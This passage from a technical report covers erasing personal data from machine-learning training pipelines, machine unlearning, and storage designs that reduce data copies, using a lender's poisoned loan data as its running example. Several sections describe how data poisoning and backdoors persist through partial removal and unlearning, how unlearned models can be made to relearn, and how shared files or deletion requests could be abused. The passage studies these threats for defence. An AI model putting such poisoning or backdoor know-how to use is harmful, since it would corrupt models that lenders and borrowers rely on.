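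Removing most of the poisoned rows may not be enough to undo their effects. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, and the harmful effects remained even after they removed 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained. If the lender found and removed 240 of the ring's 300 rows, the other 60 would still be the only loans in the table to that employer's staff, all of them repaid.

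### Erasing one borrower

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, but only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, lists six in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), including that the data is no longer necessary for its original purpose, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the processing was unlawful. An organisation can refuse if one of five exceptions applies, such as a legal duty to keep the data or a need for it in a legal claim.

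The lender could therefore refuse to erase the records it needs to collect the unpaid car loan. It would have a weaker case for keeping the data of someone who asked for a quote and never borrowed. Malta's regulator ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of a person who had asked for a quote but never bought a policy, because no law required the insurer to keep it.

Many requests fall in between. Suppose a man who has repaid a loan asks the lender to erase his data. Accounting rules may require the lender to keep a record of the loan for several years, but they don't require it to keep his data in twelve training snapshots or on an analyst's laptop. The EDPB describes one organisation that used its longest retention period for all its data because it couldn't tell which period applied to which use.

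If the lender accepts the request for everything except the accounting record, it has to do the following.

1. Find his application number and add it to the exclusion list, because his row stays in production and the nightly export would otherwise keep restoring it.
2. Delete his row from the lake file, warehouse table, feature table and all twelve snapshots, and change the export so that it applies the list too.
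3. Have the two analysts inside the company delete his row from their copies, and tell the vendor to delete it from the third.
4. Delete the loan officers' notes about him, along with their embeddings.
5. Retrain without him, then search every store again and record the result.

Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell each recipient of the data, including the vendor, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The organisation must also name the recipients if the person asks. The lender cannot notify or name the vendor unless it knows that the third analyst uploaded a file.

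Deleting records from the snapshots is awkward because they are useful for never changing. Once the man's row is gone, the March snapshot no longer matches its signed hash, and nobody can repeat the March training run exactly. The lender has to sign a new hash and record why it replaced the old one. It might prefer to remove only his name and application number, but his income, employer and postcode could still identify him. Several regulators found organisations calling this kind of partial masking anonymisation, but such masking doesn't meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

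In the EDPB's report, which draws on answers from 764 organisations to 32 regulators, half of the regulators that reported back had concerns about how organisations delete data from backups. Many organisations waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup isn't always advisable. When it isn't, the organisation should keep a record of erasure requests and apply them again after restoring a system. The lender's exclusion list could serve as this record if the lender keeps a copy outside the system it is restoring.

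Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but actual fines can be far smaller. The Dutch regulator fined one company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no procedure for them.

### What the searches cost

Shah and colleagues report that privacy requests require each customer dataset in Adobe's data lake to be accessed at least once a week. Each access reads the whole table, because the lake has no index for finding one person's rows. They estimate that deleting tables fully contained in other tables would save 150 million row scans a month in a 1.4-petabyte lake.

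That is a small saving for such a large lake. At a kilobyte per row, Adobe's saving comes to 150 GB of reading, which costs very little. If the lender searched its 18 copies once a week, it would read about 780 million rows a month, and deleting the three analysts' copies would cut that by 130 million. Deleting copies helps the lender mainly because it then has fewer places to overlook.

The lender could also make the searches faster by sorting each Parquet file by application number. The minimum and maximum stored for each part of the file would then show which parts can't contain the man's row. Handling a month's requests together would also help, since one pass can look for a thousand numbers as easily as for one. But the lender would have to make sure that nobody waited too long, because the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay". The EDPB says regulators may need to clarify what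 that means for backups.

### Orders to delete models

A model can remain after the data it was trained on is deleted. According to the EDPB's (2024) opinion on AI models, if a company trains on personal data without a legal basis, a regulator can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. A lender that can retrain in an hour would therefore have little reason to keep the old model.

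Another company that uses the model should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The developer may have to tell that company about an erasure. The GDPR doesn't apply to running a model that contains no personal data, so the original violation shouldn't affect later use of that model. But the company has to show that the model contains no personal data, and membership inference attacks make that harder.

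The man's case is less serious if the lender had a legal basis for training on his data. In any case, the next training run will replace the live model with one trained without his data. The lender can delete the models it no longer uses, unless it needs them to explain past credit decisions.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models since 2019, when its order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived even partly from Facebook users' data, as Mintz (2024), a law firm, recounts. The best-documented case is Everalbum, a photo app company that promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that it kept them indefinitely. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

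| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings of users who had not given express consent | 90 days |
| Models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users | 90 days |

Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, which no company could honestly sign without an inventory of its copies. Because of the words "in part", the lender would lose all twelve models under a similar order, even if the unlawful records were a tiny share of each snapshot.

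Weight Watchers agreed to similar terms in 2022 over data from children under 13, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, lists later orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode and the software company Avast.

The FTC may now be less willing to use this remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos and demographic data to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition models. IAPP (2026) reported that the settlement barred misleading statements about privacy but included no fines or further corrective measures. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures".

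Clarifai deleted the material anyway, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress's office on 16 April that it had deleted any models trained on it. By then, the data had been outside OkCupid for about twelve years.

Public datasets are even harder to recall, because their creators don't know who has copies. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photos, in 2019, but other people had already published cleaned and relabelled versions, which researchers continued to use.

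### Machine unlearning

A company whose model took weeks to train will want to avoid retraining it for each deletion request. Machine unlearning alters the trained model to try to make it behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but many of those for large neural networks do not.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight such methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, which a real investigator would rarely have. No method reversed all the attacks, even with a relatively large computing budget.

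In one test of unlearning, Pawelczyk and colleagues added faint random noise to some training examples and kept a record of it. Training on those examples makes the model slightly more sensitive to changes that match the noise. If unlearning succeeds, the recorded noise should match the model's sensitivities no better than fresh noise does. This test needs only one training run, while many earlier tests needed hundreds of extra models. The researchers concluded that unlearning methods "currently provide limited benefit over retraining".

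Some methods try to make the model give wrong answers on the deleted examples. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that this is the wrong goal and makes the methods unstable. A model that had never been trained on the man's loan might still predict correctly that he would repay it, because he resembles other borrowers who did.

A model's answers can also make unlearning look more successful than it is. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models which seem to have forgotten the data still differ internally from retrained models, and that attackers can exploit the difference to make the unlearned models relearn the data. In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of deleted examples more often than retrained models did. A regulator who checked only the model's answers to the original examples could miss both problems.

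Unlearning may be more useful when the investigator has found only some of the poisoned data, since retraining then leaves the backdoor in place. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified just 10% of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes an improved version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But *MUBox* (2025), which tested several methods on image models, found that results varied widely with the type and setting of the attack. One method maintained accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

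Even retraining that completely removes deleted records can harm the privacy of people who stay in the dataset. Suppose the lender publishes the median income of a group of applicants and updates it after each deletion. An attacker has filed several applications with very low incomes. Each time he has two of them erased, the median moves up to the next person's income, revealing it to him. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for certain simple tasks, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset through deletion requests. The lender's default model is not one of these tasks, and monthly retraining mixes each deletion with thousands of other changes, which probably makes the attack harder. If the lender retrained after every request and let outsiders query each new model, an attacker could see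 the effect of each deletion much more clearly.

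## Designs that train models with fewer copies

To erase one borrower's data, the lender may have to edit 17 stores of its own and rely on a vendor to edit the eighteenth. It would have less to search if it made fewer copies. Some designs let many programs read the same files. Others store instructions for making a dataset instead of the dataset itself, and others send the training job to the data.

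### The lakehouse

A lakehouse keeps data as files in a cheap data lake, but people can query and update the files as if they were tables in a warehouse. A table format makes this possible. *The Data Lakehouse* describes it as a layer of metadata that presents a group of files as one table.

Armbrust, Das and colleagues explain in *Delta Lake* that the simple design of cloud storage makes it difficult to support transactions, which are sets of changes that take effect completely or not at all. Hoseini and colleagues recount that Databricks introduced Delta Lake in 2019 to let data lakes support transactions and keep old versions of data. Apache Iceberg is a rival format that several large data warehouses can read.

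If the lender stored its cleaned loan table in the lake as an Iceberg table, reports and training jobs could read the same files, so nobody would have to export the table for training. The lender would still have a raw table and a cleaned one, because cleaning changes the data.

In *Enterprise Data Science Platform*, Miyamoto and Kasuga (2025) describe a lakehouse they deployed at a company. If each of *m* query programs needs its own copy of *n* datasets, the company can end up with *n* × *m* copies, but if the programs share files, it needs only *n*. They followed seven datasets through a month of updates and found no extra copies.

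Shared files were slower to query than a warehouse's internal tables. Miyamoto and Kasuga tested a table of 4.8 million places in Japan, which took up 1.35 GB. BigQuery, Google's warehouse, took 3.17 seconds to count places by category in the shared files and 1.20 seconds in its internal table. The paper gives this 2.6-fold slowdown as the worst case, but its figures for Snowflake on the same query (1.15 seconds against 0.42) come to 2.7. The slowdown hardly matters for a monthly training run. However, the tests normally returned at most 10,000 rows, so they don't show how long it takes to read a whole training set.

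Miyamoto and Kasuga also report that sharing data between two warehouses took 33% to 44% fewer steps. Three language models counted those steps from a checklist, and nobody timed engineers doing the work. Someone who uses only BigQuery needed six steps to reach the shared files, compared with three for an internal table.

Access control was one of the harder problems, because each query program checks users in its own way. Miyamoto and Kasuga based permissions on the cloud provider's storage roles and matched each program's accounts to them. Storage permissions usually cover whole files, so if the lender wanted some analysts to see loans without incomes, it might need a second copy of the table without that column.

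### How a new version stores only what changed

With a table format such as Iceberg, the lender can use old versions of the feature table instead of its twelve monthly snapshots. This reduces copying because the versions share every data file that hasn't changed.

According to Apache's Iceberg specification, each version of a table, called a "snapshot", points to one or more manifests, which list the table's data files with some statistics about each file. Despite its name, making a snapshot doesn't copy the table. A job that changes the table writes the new data files first and then replaces the old metadata in a single step, so no reader sees a partial change.

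Suppose the lender's 10 GB feature table has 100 files of 100,000 rows each, and 100,000 rows change every month. The space needed to store twelve monthly versions depends on how the feature job writes the changes.

| How the job writes each month's changes | New data per month | Twelve versions |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilds the whole table | 10 GB | 120 GB |
| Rewrites every file with a changed row, when changes are scattered | 10 GB | 120 GB |
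| Rewrites every file with a changed row, when all changes are in ten files | 1 GB | 21 GB |
| Marks old rows as deleted and writes only the new rows | About 0.1 GB | About 11.1 GB |

The lender's feature job rebuilds the whole table every night. If it kept doing that, switching to Iceberg would save nothing, because every version would consist of new files. The lender has to rewrite the job so that it finds and writes only the changes.

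Rewriting only the affected files may not help much either. If 100 rows scattered at random changed, they would fall in about 63 of the 100 files. According to Apache Iceberg's *Iceberg Table Spec*, version 2 of the format added a way to avoid these rewrites. A job can write a small delete file that marks rows as deleted and leave the original data files unchanged.

With this method, the woman with the car loan would have two rows in the feature table's history. One shows her in good standing and the other, written in September, shows her in default. She now has 13 rows, one in the feature table and one in each snapshot.

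However, every read takes longer because the reader has to skip the marked rows. Engineers therefore run compaction jobs, which merge files and drop deleted rows. Compacting the whole table writes another 10 GB, and the old files stay for as long as the lender keeps the versions that use them. Miyamoto and Kasuga did not study how often their tables would need compaction.

Deletion marks also make erasure harder. When a borrower asks for his data to be erased, a deletion mark leaves his row in the Parquet file, where anyone who opens the file without going through Iceberg can read it. A training script that read the file this way would train on deleted rows and outdated labels. To remove the borrower's data completely, the lender has to rewrite the file and drop every old version that lists the original file, possibly all twelve.

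### Tampering with shared files

Version 3 of Iceberg can help an investigator find altered rows because, according to Databricks, every row has a permanent identifier and a number that shows when it last changed. If someone relabelled 300 loans through the normal software in May, the lender could list the rows that changed that month and check them against payment records. The number doesn't show who made a change or whether it was correct. Upgrading an older table also doesn't fill in past changes, according to AWS's *Working with Apache Iceberg V3*.

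An attacker who can write directly to the storage could do more damage when dataset versions share files than when each version is a separate snapshot. The lender's April and May versions, for example, may both list the same data file. If someone replaces that file and keeps its name, both versions change, and comparing them doesn't reveal the alteration. With separate snapshots, altering the May file would leave April's intact, so the lender could compare the two.

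The lender should therefore hash each data file when a job writes it, sign the list of hashes for each monthly version, and prevent anyone from overwriting existing files. It should also keep a backup under a different key. Signing each version takes little work because only the new files need hashing, although the training job should still check every file.

Iceberg's metadata file gets a new name with every change, but some programs need a fixed address, so Miyamoto and Kasuga added a pointer file that always leads to the newest metadata. This file is also sensitive, because anyone who could edit it could send those programs to an old or false version of the table.

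### Branches instead of working copies

Analysts copy data partly because they want to change it without affecting anyone else. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a lakehouse that lets them do this on a branch, an idea borrowed from git. Three of the six authors work for Bauplan, which sells the system.

GitLake records which version of every table was current after each change. A branch is a pointer to one of these records, so creating a branch copies no data. If an analyst changes some labels on her branch, GitLake stores the new files, and everyone else still sees the main version. She can delete the branch or ask someone to merge it. In production, 95% of branches took about 80 milliseconds or less to create, even when customers were creating hundreds of thousands a week.

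Branches also protect against jobs that fail halfway. Suppose the lender keeps features and labels in separate tables, and a job crashes after updating only the features. Each table is valid by itself, but a model trained on them would pair new features with old labels. GitLake runs each job on a temporary branch and merges the branch only if every step succeeds.

Sheng and colleagues found a flaw when they tested a formal model of this design. GitLake keeps a failed job's branch so that engineers can investigate. Someone can create a second branch from the failed one and later merge it, which brings the half-finished tables into the main version. Banning branches made from other branches would prevent this, but such branches are useful, and the researchers left the problem for later work.

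The merge is a good point to check for poisoning, because a person can inspect the changed rows before a training job uses them. If a bad change gets through, the lender can return the table to an earlier version. Sheng and colleagues warn that people may not be able to review changes as fast as AI agents propose them. A branch also doesn't stop an analyst who can read the data from downloading it.

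### Datasets stored as instructions

Khan and colleagues, at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory and the University of Oxford, built a data virtualisation service for machine learning teams. Older virtualisation software mainly helps people reach data stored elsewhere. This service also stores the steps that turn the source data into a training set.

Normally, a developer applies a function *F* to some source datasets and saves the result:

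Y = F(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

The service instead saves links to everything needed to compute *Y*:

[Φ(F), Ψ(X₁), Ψ(X₂), …, Ψ(Xₙ)]

Here Φ(*F*) is a link to the function and each Ψ(*X*) is a link to a source dataset. A small virtual dataset, *Z*, replaces *Y*. When training software opens *Z*, the service follows the links back to real files, runs the function and returns the result. If a source is itself virtual, the service follows its links too.

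The records from three wind farms show how the steps build on one another. They consist of 95 files, each covering one event at a turbine and containing about 50,000 to 65,000 rows.

1. A developer selects the 59 columns that all three farms have in common and merges the files. The virtual dataset is a list of 95 new identifiers, each with a link to its original file. The identifiers are new because two farms might have used the same one.
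2. One developer picks a single measurement from the merged dataset, to train a model that classifies an event as normal or faulty. Another picks four measurements, for a model that finds where each event starts and ends.
3. Each developer divides the selection into training, validation and test sets, which are again lists of links.

Saving the merged table in full would take about 2.6 GB (roughly 320 million values at eight bytes each), and saving each later selection and split would add to that. With virtual datasets, a developer who wants to try ten selections needs only ten short specifications.

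Khan and colleagues used the service in six applications: image models, speech enhancement, river forecasting, wind turbine faults, equations from physics, and fusion reactor data. In the physics project, developers had been storing thousands of sets of sample points, chosen with different methods and random seeds. The service instead stores the method and the seed, and picks the points again when someone needs them.

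Most of the reported results are about the models. For example, the wind turbine model identified gearbox faults with 93% accuracy. That doesn't show whether virtualisation helped, since the same model trained on ordinary files should do equally well. The paper gives no figures for storage saved and no timings for the slowdown, which it describes as "mostly unnoticeable" on a laptop and negligible on a cloud system. It lists central access control and audit trails as benefits without testing either. The six applications are decent evidence that the method suits many kinds of research data, but little evidence that it is secure.

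The lender could define its March training set as a link to the cleaned loan table, a link to the feature code, and a random seed for the split. The four extra splits that its developers might otherwise save would become four short files. But both links have to name a version, and the lender has to keep the version of the table from the end of March.

Virtualisation makes provenance easier to trace, because the specification already lists the sources and steps, but it can also spread poisoning faster. If someone alters the feature code, every virtual dataset that links to the code's newest version changes the next time a job opens it, and there may be no older saved result to compare it with. The lender should protect the code as carefully as the data.

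### The Data Station

*The Data Station* (Castro Fernandez, Chard and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system in which analysts never see the data. Owners put their datasets into the Station, which seals both the datasets and any models or reports made from them. Users send in tasks and receive only the results they have permission to see.

A user describes each task in a "task capsule" with three parts. The first specifies what to compute, for example a model that sorts cases into two classes. The second defines success, such as an accuracy of at least 0.8. Because the user can't check the source data in person, the third sets conditions on it, such as a maximum age of one week. The Station then searches for suitable datasets, combines them, runs the task and requests any approval it needs before releasing the result.

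This would suit the vendor that wanted to test a fraud model on the lender's data. The vendor could send its model to the lender, and the lender could send back the number of known frauds the model caught, so no applications would leave the lender.

The proposal leaves much of the work to people. For example, the Station may need a person to decide whether to join two tables on home address or work address. Castro Fernandez and colleagues suggest rewarding employees who answer such questions, perhaps with 30 minutes of free time.

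Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a version of the system in *Data Station*. Data owners write rules that specify who may run which function on which dataset. The lender could let the vendor run "test fraud model" on its loan table and nothing else. Such a rule comes closer than ordinary read access to controlling what the data is used for.

Each function runs in an isolated container that can open only the permitted files. Software between the container and the disk records every file the function opens. If a result depends on data whose owner hasn't approved its release, the Station holds the result until the owner decides. A log records every request, rule check and release, which gives an auditor a much better record than a list of who opened a table.

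The Station can also run on a computer that the data owners don't trust. Xia and colleagues used AMD processors that encrypt memory, and the Station encrypts everything it writes to disk. Their version couldn't use GPUs in this mode and ran on only one machine. They call the log tamper-proof, but also say that an attacker who controls the machine could corrupt it by adding random bytes. This could destroy evidence, even if forging a believable entry would be much harder.

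The checks take little time compared with training. Finding the data that a function could use took about 12 seconds with 5,000 datasets and 100 functions, which made half a million rules.

Despite the Station's purpose, the system copies each dataset from the owner's computers to the Station when the owner registers it. This would be a nineteenth copy for the lender, unless the lender moved its feature table into the Station and trained there.

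Approved results can also expose information about the training data. Some simple models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, contain all their training rows, so releasing the model releases the data. Other models can reveal who was in the training set.

Sealing the data prevents analysts from tampering with it but makes poisoning harder to notice. A data scientist browsing the loan table might wonder why 300 borrowers work for a company nobody has heard of, but a user of the Station never sees those rows. The lender would need to either let a few people inspect the rows or run checks on them as approved functions.

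People who can see rows of data may copy them, even when software tracks the data closely. *DBOS* (DBOS Committee, 2020) proposed an operating system built on a database, which could track personal data as it moves between programs. The committee accepted that this wouldn't stop someone from displaying the data on a screen and copying it from there.

### When computation can't go to the data

*Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (Zhu and Castro Fernandez, 2024) describes a later system, built for Apple devices, that runs the computation on the user's own device. Normally, a weather app sends the user's location to the company's server, and the user can't tell what else the company does with it. In this design, the developer supplies a query for the data and the code that will use it. Trusted software on the device runs both and gives the app only the output. The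 user approves the whole arrangement, including the purpose, rather than just access to the location.

They rewrote the data handling of ten open-source iPhone apps and found that most of it fitted this design with very little slowdown. But the system handles one person's data at a time, so a computation that combines many people's data still needs a copy, which the user has to approve explicitly. Training a loan default model requires such a copy because it has to compare borrowers who repaid with borrowers who didn't.

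### Training inside the database

The lender could also train its model in the database where the loan records are already stored. *JoinBoost* (Huang, Sen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that trains models made of decision trees this way, using only SQL.

A decision tree divides borrowers into groups with similar outcomes. To choose a division, the algorithm doesn't need to see individual rows. It needs only the number of borrowers in each group, *C*, and the sum of their outcomes, *S*. If a group of *C*₁ borrowers with sum *S*₁ splits off, the improvement is

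S₁²/C₁ + (S − S₁)²/(C − C₁) − S²/C

Suppose a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, and 4 of 10 borrowers defaulted. Four of the 10 have high debts, and 3 of those 4 defaulted. Splitting by debt reduces the variation by 9/4 + 1/6 − 16/10, or about 0.82. The variation before the split was 4 − 16/10 = 2.4, so the split removes about a third of it. The database can compute these totals for every possible split and return only the totals.

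JoinBoost also avoids a copy that ordinary training software needs, because it computes the totals without saving a joined table. XGBoost and LightGBM expect a single table, so a developer with data in several tables has to join them first. When Huang and colleagues joined all the tables in a 1.2 GB film database, the result was more than 1 TB.

Gradient boosting is the hard part. Each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, so the database has to update one value per row after every tree. With 100 trees and 10 million loans, that is a billion updates. Ordinary databases protect each update with logging that training doesn't need. Huang and colleagues changed fewer than 100 lines of the database DuckDB so that it could write a whole new column and swap it for the old one. With this change, JoinBoost trained gradient boosting models 1.1 times as fast as LightGBM. It trained random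 forests, which don't need these updates, three times as fast as LightGBM.

JoinBoost got good speed for gradient boosting without changing DuckDB by keeping the main table outside the database, in a Python program's memory. It also saves intermediate results as tables. The lender could still train in the warehouse instead of exporting snapshots, if the warehouse kept old versions of its data. The warehouse's permissions would apply to the training job, and the SQL log would record which columns the job read. A false label in the warehouse would still affect the model as before.

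Training a model with a SQL command can still copy data out of the database. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that Azure, Redshift, BigQuery and Snowflake all did this, exporting the data to an outside library. According to AWS's documentation, Redshift starts training by exporting the data to S3 storage.

According to AWS's *Use cases*, Redshift also limits the export to 1,000,000 cells (rows times columns) by default and takes a sample if there are more. If the lender trained on 20 columns and kept the default limit, the model would learn from about 50,000 of the lender's 10 million loans.

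### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each trains the model on its own records and sends the changes in the model's internal numbers to a server, which combines them into a shared model. Each organisation still needs a local training set, and its own pipeline may still make copies. The lender's loan data is all in one company, so federated learning would remove none of its 18 copies. It would be useful if the lender wanted to train a fraud model with other lenders.

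Xia and colleagues compared federated learning with their Data Station by dividing three datasets among eight participants. On chest X-rays, federated training took 11 hours to reach about the accuracy that the Station reached in 4. On a simple model that predicted people's incomes, one of the two federated systems did about as well as the Station. Predicting incomes is closer to credit scoring, so the lender shouldn't assume a threefold slowdown. But each participant had a random share of the data, which helps federated learning, and real lenders have different kinds of customers.

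The model updates that participants send can reveal some of their training data. Adding random noise reduces this leak but makes the model less accurate. Poisoning is also harder to investigate, because the server never receives the training rows. If one lender's labels were false, the others would have to rely on that lender to find them.

### How many of the lender's copies would remain

The table shows what each design could do if the lender adopted only that design, assuming the two analysts inside the company stop making their own copies when they have a good alternative.

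| Design | Copies it could remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lakehouse with versions and branches | Twelve snapshots, two analysts' copies | Lake file, cleaned table, feature table with old versions of changed rows, vendor's copy |
| Data virtualisation without old versions | Two analysts' copies | The other 16 |
| Data Station beside the current pipeline | Two analysts' copies, vendor's copy | The 15 pipeline copies, plus one in the Station |
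| Training inside a warehouse that keeps old versions | Twelve snapshots | Lake file, warehouse table with old versions, feature table, three analysts' copies |
| Federated learning | None | All 18 |

The lakehouse removes the most copies because it replaces the snapshots and also gives analysts somewhere to work. If each of the four remaining stores has the same hypothetical 1% yearly chance of exposure as before, the chance that at least one is exposed in a year falls from 16.5% to 3.9%.

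The lakehouse reduces the risk of poisoning only slightly, because it removes only the newest snapshot from the four stores that currently feed the next model. With three stores left, the yearly chance that someone alters at least one falls from 3.9% to 3.0%.

### Caches and temporary files

These counts leave out temporary data. A design that avoids saving a dataset often has to recompute it each time it is used, so engineers save the result to avoid the delay.

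Khan and colleagues' service caches transformed data, which they say makes it faster than the usual method. They don't describe when the service clears the cache or who can read it. The original Data Station proposal also includes a cache of results. The version Xia and colleagues built lets functions write temporary files, but encrypts them on untrusted machines. GitLake keeps the branches of failed jobs. Miyamoto and Kasuga suggest copying frequently used data back into a warehouse's internal tables when speed matters. Redshift deletes its exported training data when training is complete, but the lender should check that this also happens when a job fails.

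Deleting a record from the source table doesn't remove it from a cached training set. Suppose a virtual training set is cached on Monday, and the lender deletes a borrower's row from the source table on Tuesday. A training job that reads the cache on Wednesday will still use his data to build the new model, even though the specification points to a table that no longer contains it.

The lender can prevent this by labelling each cached result with the versions of the table and code that produced it. The service would not reuse Monday's result on Wednesday, because the table has a new version. Each cache also needs an expiry date and permissions as strict as those of its source. Until the cached files expire, the lender should include them in any search for a borrower's application number.

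## Deciding when a separate copy is justified

Every design that reduces copying still leaves the lender with several data stores, and the lender has to decide which ones to keep. Standards bodies in Canada, and later internationally, have backed a strict rule that a new application should share existing data instead of getting its own copy.

### What the zero-copy standards ask for

Zero-copy integration gives several applications controlled access to one shared dataset instead of separate copies. Canada published a national standard for it in February 2023. The Standards Council of Canada's *Data governance* (2023) describes the standard's contents as "minimum requirements". According to Blocks and Files' *Canada wants to phase out data copying*, under the standard organisations "shall avoid" creating data silos (databases that serve a single application) when they add new software. They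 also "shall adopt" an architecture in which many applications share a single copy.

The international version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data governance — Data collaboration framework*, came out in October 2025. It is less strict, using "should" instead of "shall" and "minimum recommendations" instead of requirements.

If the lender followed it, the loan software, the reports and the training job would all use one physical table, though each could arrange the columns in its own way. The person responsible for the loan data would set the access rules, down to a single cell if necessary, and the data platform would enforce them for every application. If that person hid incomes from the marketing team, the team couldn't see them in any report or notebook.

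According to the standard's introduction, copying transfers control of data from its owner to the software that moves it, which makes uniform access rules, deletion and auditing "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The work needed to erase one borrower from 18 copies supports this. The introduction also says that each new silo needs connections to older systems. The number of connections can grow quickly, but not exponentially as the introduction claims. If every pair of *n* applications exchanged data, they would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, or 45 for 10 applications and 190 for 20, and most pairs have nothing to exchange.

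According to a note on its scope, the international standard does not cover data exchanges or how organisations use their data, including for AI. This is odd, because its introduction lists machine learning and generative AI among the systems that should work on the shared data. The lender can therefore use the standard to work out how to give its training job access to loan records, but not to decide whether a marketing model may use them or how to check them for poisoning.

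The Canadian text opened for public comment in October 2025, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Data Governance Standard up for review and comment* (2025). The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Publication of CAN/DGSI 100-9, Revised Edition* announces a new edition aligned with the international one. The new edition still calls for separating data from applications, sharing access instead of copies and enforcing access rules centrally.

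### Who backs the standards

The software company Cinchy championed the idea and created the Data Collaboration Alliance, the nonprofit that helped launch the Canadian standard, as Greenberg (2023) explains in *For enterprise APIs, is Zero-Copy Integration the David to big data's Goliath?* Cinchy sells software for sharing data in this way, and its chief executive, Dan DeMers, sat on the committee responsible for the standard. The committee had more than 240 members, but only 12 voted on the text that became the international standard: five producers, three users, two from government and two representing general interests. ISO and IEC then adopted the text through a procedure for specifications written elsewhere.

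Companies often sponsor standards that suit their products. The argument may still be right, but claims of benefit need independent evidence. DeMers told Greenberg that copying data takes up half the IT capacity of every complex organisation in the world, but the article gives no source for the figure.

The announcements and press coverage don't name any organisation that follows the standard, and they report no measured saving or fall in breaches. BSI's *Information technology. Data governance. Data collaboration framework* (2025) is a British republication of the international text, so it shows that another standards body accepted the standard, but it isn't evidence that anyone uses it. Bloor Research's *Cinchy* (2024) quotes a customer who says Cinchy's product eliminated many spreadsheets and manual downloads. This is encouraging anecdotal evidence for the product, but the customer was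 not assessing the standard.

The name can also mislead an auditor. Salesforce uses "zero copy" for its own feature that reads outside databases without moving the data, so a supplier that advertises zero-copy access may never have looked at the standard.

### Objections to a single shared copy

Backups are the obvious problem for a standard that discourages copying. Blocks and Files asked W. Curtis Preston of Druva, which sells backup services, what the Canadian standard meant for his business. He had no objection to applications sharing data, and said a separate copy for backup was "an entirely different concept". That seems right, because the clauses of the international text are aimed at copies made for particular applications. The text never mentions backups, but its introduction calls for automated "recoverability".

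A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 shows why the distinction matters. It destroyed G-Drive, a shared store with about 125,000 government users. According to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, G-Drive had no backup because, an official explained, it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly lost a great deal of data because its staff had kept all their work there instead of on their own computers.

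Officials believed that final reports had survived, because staff also filed documents for approval in a second system. This duplication, which the standards try to remove, had therefore preserved some of the data. A planned backup would have preserved the drafts as well. The government now wants to be able to restore its most important systems within an hour of a disaster (최, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*).

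Speed is a harder objection to answer. Matt McLarty, chief technology officer of Salesforce's MuleSoft, told Greenberg that companies keep operational and analytical data apart because they are processed so differently. ISO/IEC partly concede this in a note that performance, latency, security separation or offline use may make zero-copy designs unviable. I think this is a good reason for one analytical copy, but it doesn't justify a second copy made because the first is in an inconvenient format.

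Training runs also have to be repeatable, and a shared table keeps changing. The lender can rerun training on an old version of the table, but only if it changes the default settings. Databricks' *Work with table history* says that its software blocks queries to versions more than seven days old by default, and warns customers not to use table history as a long-term backup. A lender that deleted its March snapshot and relied on the defaults could lose access to March's data in the second week of April.

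Extending the retention period to a year would take much more storage, because the setting applies to every version, not only those from the end of each month. The lender's feature job rebuilds the 10 GB table every night, so a year of versions would take up about 3.65 TB. The lender should first make the job write only the changed rows, which would cut the total to roughly 11 GB.

Older systems often can't work from shared data. A loan program bought 15 years ago may work only with its own tables, and the lender's credit bureau will send a report but won't open its database. McLarty compared the zero-copy idea to a subway for Los Angeles, which makes sense in principle, but nobody will tear down the city to build it. The standard's promoters reply that it applies to new projects. The Digital Governance Council and Data Collaboration Alliance's *'Zero-Copy Integration' Innovation Framework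 Published as National Standard of Canada* recommends reducing silos project by project and leaving existing systems in place.

DeMers adds that a company can connect an old system to the shared data once, as a "final copy", and keep the two synchronised. The standard doesn't define how to do this. Connecting the system would also increase the number of copies at first, since the old system keeps its data. If the lender never retired its old loan program, it would be left with a nineteenth copy.

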